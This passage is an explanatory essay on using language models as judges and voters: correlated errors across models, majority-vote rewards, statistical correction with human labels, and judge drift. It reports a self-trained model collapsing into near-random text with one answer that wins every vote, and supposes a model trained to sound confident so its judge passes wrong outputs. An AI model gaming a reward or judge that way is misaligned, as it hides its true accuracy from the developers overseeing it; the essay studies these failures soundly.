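With a correlation of 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than its best member at 71.8%, and on a second dataset it did clearly worse than its best member. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

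Kohli's standard was the majority opinion of 100 people, and a third of the items were those on which people disagreed most, so some of the shared errors may be debatable. But models also share errors on law questions that have an official answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

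Choosing judges from different families helps less than one might hope. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, they both accept the same false claim at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Using one method of reading models' verdicts from their activations, Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation between models' errors of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing both error rates to 15% would lower that share to 6.8%. In their data, mixing families reduced shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9% with that method but raised them from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

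### Does common training text explain them?

Shared training text is an obvious possible cause of shared errors, because two models that learn from the same mistaken pages should tend to repeat the same mistakes. But Kim and colleagues had no measure of how much training text the models shared. Their regression used company, architecture, size and accuracy, and explained between 34% and 61% of the variation in how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer.

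The same pattern could have other causes. Models that err seldom split evenly among the wrong options. If 70% of them choose one option and 15% choose each of the other two, two models that both err will choose the same wrong option about 54% of the time, even if their choices are otherwise unrelated. Text the models have in common may well explain why they tend to choose that option, but the wording of the question could also explain it.

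Mistakes in the answer key are another possible explanation. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) gives the example of a question that all four models answered D, though the official answer is B. Suppose 3% of a key is wrong and a model gives the true answer to those questions. They account for 3 of the 10 points the model loses if it scores 90%, but 3 of the 5 it loses if it scores 95%. This alone would make better models look more alike in their errors.

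Some overlap has nothing to do with knowledge. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) tested 24 models and looked for questions that they tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from differences in overall ability, the largest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the content, and most of it depended on one very small model.

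Forecasts of real events avoid faulty answer keys, but correlated errors in them are hard to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions. Error here is the forecast probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Two perfect forecasters who both gave a 60% chance of rain would have identical errors whether or not it rained. High correlation is therefore expected from good forecasters as well as from bad ones with the same misconceptions.

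*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) uses a simple calculation to show how models fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained network could still share errors. Suppose half of all pretrained networks lead to models that get a certain question wrong 40% of the time, and the other half lead to models that never do. On average, two models built on separately trained networks will both be wrong 4% of the time, compared with 8% for two built on the same network. Repeating only the fine-tuning can't generally fix this.

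The best test would be to train identical networks on separate collections of text and see which errors they still share. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) notes that fully separate training data is unattainable at the scale of current models. Researchers could still train networks on two smaller collections and plant a false claim in one of them. Overlapping training text probably explains some shared errors, but nobody yet knows what proportion.

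### When the majority vote becomes the reward

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning, using the model's most common answer to each problem in place of the known correct one. The model attempted each problem 32 times and earned a reward of 1 for every attempt that matched that answer.

The correct answer to the earlier problem about pairs of whole numbers was 117. Suppose four of eight attempts count the two lines' shared origin twice and give 118, three give 117, and one gives another answer. The vote then rewards 118, and training makes the correct answer less likely.

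Even so, the method worked well at first. On two of three training sets, it roughly matched the best results of training on true answers, and at its peak it about doubled the original model's accuracy on new problems. On the third set, it kept pace for a while, peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The reward jumped just as accuracy on new problems fell, because the model had begun to write near-random text followed by the same final answer almost regardless of the question, and that answer won every vote. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping before the collapse, but finding that point requires a small set of problems with true answers.

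*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation for the early success. Each training step combines adjustments from many problems, and a problem's own adjustment accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. Adjustments from correct votes partly share a direction, while those from wrong votes largely cancel because the mistakes behind them are unrelated, such as forgetting the origin in one problem and misreading a triangle in another. In one batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, and the combined step still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

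Wilson and colleagues also changed the true rewards. Flipping 30% of them at random shortened the expected step by 60% but did not change its direction. Flipping the same share by a single rule, which penalised the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest wrong ones, ruined the direction. Voting should therefore fail where a model has the same misconception across many problems. Training on true answers still gave better final results, even though the individual steps were similar.

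### Correcting a judge with a few true labels

An evaluation tool can agree with people on most answers and still get the average wrong. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an automated judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers to legal questions, but it passed 62.1% of the answers while the raters passed 72.0%. Its mistakes did not cancel out because it wrongly failed 10.8% of all answers and wrongly passed only 0.9%.

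Prediction-powered inference is a method for correcting this kind of bias. The judge marks a large number of outputs, people mark a small random sample, and the sample shows how far the judge's average is off. Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 outputs. People then check 200 more, of which the judge has also passed 80%, and find that it wrongly passed 28 and wrongly failed 8. The corrected rate is

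0.80 − (28 − 8)/200 = 0.70

The margin of error comes from both samples. The judge's verdicts have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The difference between its verdict and the truth is 1 for 14% of the outputs, −1 for 4% and 0 for the rest, which gives a variance of 0.18 − 0.10² = 0.17. The variance of the corrected rate is therefore

0.16/10,000 + 0.17/200 ≈ 0.00087

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of this, or about 5.8 percentage points. Almost all of it comes from the 200 labels, so even a million more verdicts from the judge would barely narrow it.

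The 200 human labels alone would also give 70%, with a margin of 6.4 points. Reducing that margin to 5.8 would take about 242 human labels, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts have saved people from checking about 42 outputs. Averaging the corrected rate with the plain human rate reduces the margin further. With the best weights here, 0.61 and 0.39 respectively, the margin falls to 5.3 points, which would take about 282 human labels alone. Unlimited verdicts from the judge would raise that equivalent to about 285.

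The human labels have to be independent of the judge. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that people who see a machine's verdict before forming their own often approve it even when it is wrong. If the checkers in this example had approved every verdict, the corrected rate would have stayed at 80%.

### How many labels a judge can save

The largest share of labels that any unbiased correction can save is ρ², the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. In the worked example, ρ² is 0.30, so with the judge's help 70 labels can do the work of 100. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge is no better than the model it judges. The judge then can't save more than half the labels, however many outputs it marks. The theorem has these conditions:

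- Each output is either right or wrong, and people label a random sample.
- The correction is unbiased, meaning that it gives the true rate on average.
- The judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model produces a right output.

A judge can come close to the limit if, for example, the model is right 90% of the time and the judge catches every error but also rejects a ninth of the right answers. This judge is also right 90% of the time, although only half of its rejections are correct. With it, each true label is worth at most 1.8 labels used without a judge. A judge that passes every answer is also right 90% of the time but saves no labels, so high agreement with the true labels doesn't show that a judge is useful.

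The worked example falls outside the theorem because the judge agrees with people 82% of the time and the model is right only 70% of the time. Dorner and colleagues give a more general limit that covers this case. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, where ε is at most 1, each label is worth at most 2/ε. Here ε is 18/30, so the limit is 3.3, but each label is worth only 1.4. In their experiments with pass-or-fail verdicts, each label was worth more than two only when one of the strongest models of the time judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. When the judge gave probabilities instead, the value also rose slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was only about 5% less accurate than its judge.

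The theorem matters most for new models, because an older judge is often worse at the task than the model it evaluates. It matters less where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. For example, a judge that cannot write a program may still be able to run it and check whether the output is correct.

### Drift

A correction may be wrong within months of being measured. Bavaresco (2025) points out that a company can retrain or retire a closed model at any time, which makes later comparisons invalid or impossible. If a chatbot's pass rate rises from 80% to 84% after the company updates the judge, the chatbot may have improved or the judge may have become more lenient. Keeping a copy of the judge avoids this problem, but the copy may become less reliable when the chatbot starts to write in ways that were absent from the judge's training data. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned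 LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) investigate how well specially trained judges perform over time.

A correction that works for one model may also not work for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this makes comparisons between models more fragile than estimates for a single model. For example, taking 10 points off every model's score would be unfair to a model whose good answers the judge fails because of their plain style.

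Benchmarks don't change when a company updates a model, but they contain mistakes. Krumdick and colleagues checked GPT-4's reference answers to their 40 MT-Bench questions and found that 15 were wrong or had faulty reasoning. Benchmark questions and answers can also leak into training text. *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks* (2020) found that accuracy was 3 to 10% higher on test questions that resembled passages in the pretraining text, though those questions may also have been easier. If 5% of a leaked answer key is wrong, a model that has memorised the key scores 100%, while one that answers every question correctly scores 95%.

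Optimisation can break the link between a score and the truth even if the judge and benchmark stay the same. Suppose developers train the model from the worked example to score higher with its judge. Of its original outputs, 16% were wrong and the judge failed them. After training, most of these are still wrong but sound more confident, and the judge passes 15 of those 16 points. Its pass rate rises from 80% to 95%, while the true rate stays at 70%. Subtracting the old correction of 10 points would give 85%, and the developers would need new labels to discover that the correction should now be 25 points. Shafayat and colleagues' collapsing model was an extreme case, in which the model's answers agreed with one another almost perfectly but had hardly any connection to the problems.

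### What the tools do well

Human experts are a difficult standard to compare these tools with because their marking is slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other. A good judge model can come close to human marking when it is given the correct answers. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), GPT-4o marked 235 responses this way and agreed with one human rater on 90.2% of them and with another on 86.0%. A model might check a thousand responses in minutes, and developers would probably check far fewer if they had to wait weeks for experts.

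The flipped answers show that agreement alone can't prove anything, but real models don't usually get everything backwards. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the panel overall. That is far below the near-certainty that nine independent votes would give, but agreement is still useful for deciding which items a person should check first.

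Agreement can also be a good way to choose among answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used several models' answers to choose among another model's attempts at competition problems. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, this method selected the correct answer to 17 of 30 problems, compared with 11 for the model's own most common answer and 9 for a single model acting as a checker. Thirty problems is a small test, but the method also beat the single checker on six other benchmarks. It works because models often make different mistakes on such problems, whereas the models in the Colombian test tended to choose the same wrong option.

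*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) cites an earlier forecasting experiment in which the median of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from a crowd of 925 people. But the experiment used only 31 questions, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews judges that carry out explicit checks before giving a verdict. A judge that runs a program, looks up a statute or requests a measurement no longer relies only on what it learned in training. Its verdict then depends partly on the quality of the check, and it can still choose the wrong check or misread the result.

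### When a substitute counts as stable

An evaluation tool can reliably stand in for ground truth only if it stays accurate when conditions change, so agreement with experts on one batch of outputs isn't enough evidence. To test the tool, developers would have to reword the outputs, bring in a new model, replace the judge and train against the score, collecting fresh human labels each time. The tool passes if its errors stay within a tolerance chosen in advance. It can pass for one kind of question and fail for another, so a result for arithmetic is weak evidence of how it will do on medical advice.

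A proof checker can easily stand in for ground truth on whether a formal proof is valid. A model judge with verified reference answers has a reasonable chance of doing so on questions with clear answers, although it still needs testing against a model trained to get high scores from it. A judge without references is unlikely to be an adequate substitute on questions it can't answer. Majority voting as a reward has already failed under optimisation pressure, at least in Shafayat and colleagues' longer runs.

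Detecting a small shift in the judge's bias takes many labels. In the worked example, 200 labels before a change and 200 after it could miss a shift of up to about 8 percentage points. Detecting a shift of 2 points would take roughly 3,300 labels each time, and leading models often differ by less than 2 points.
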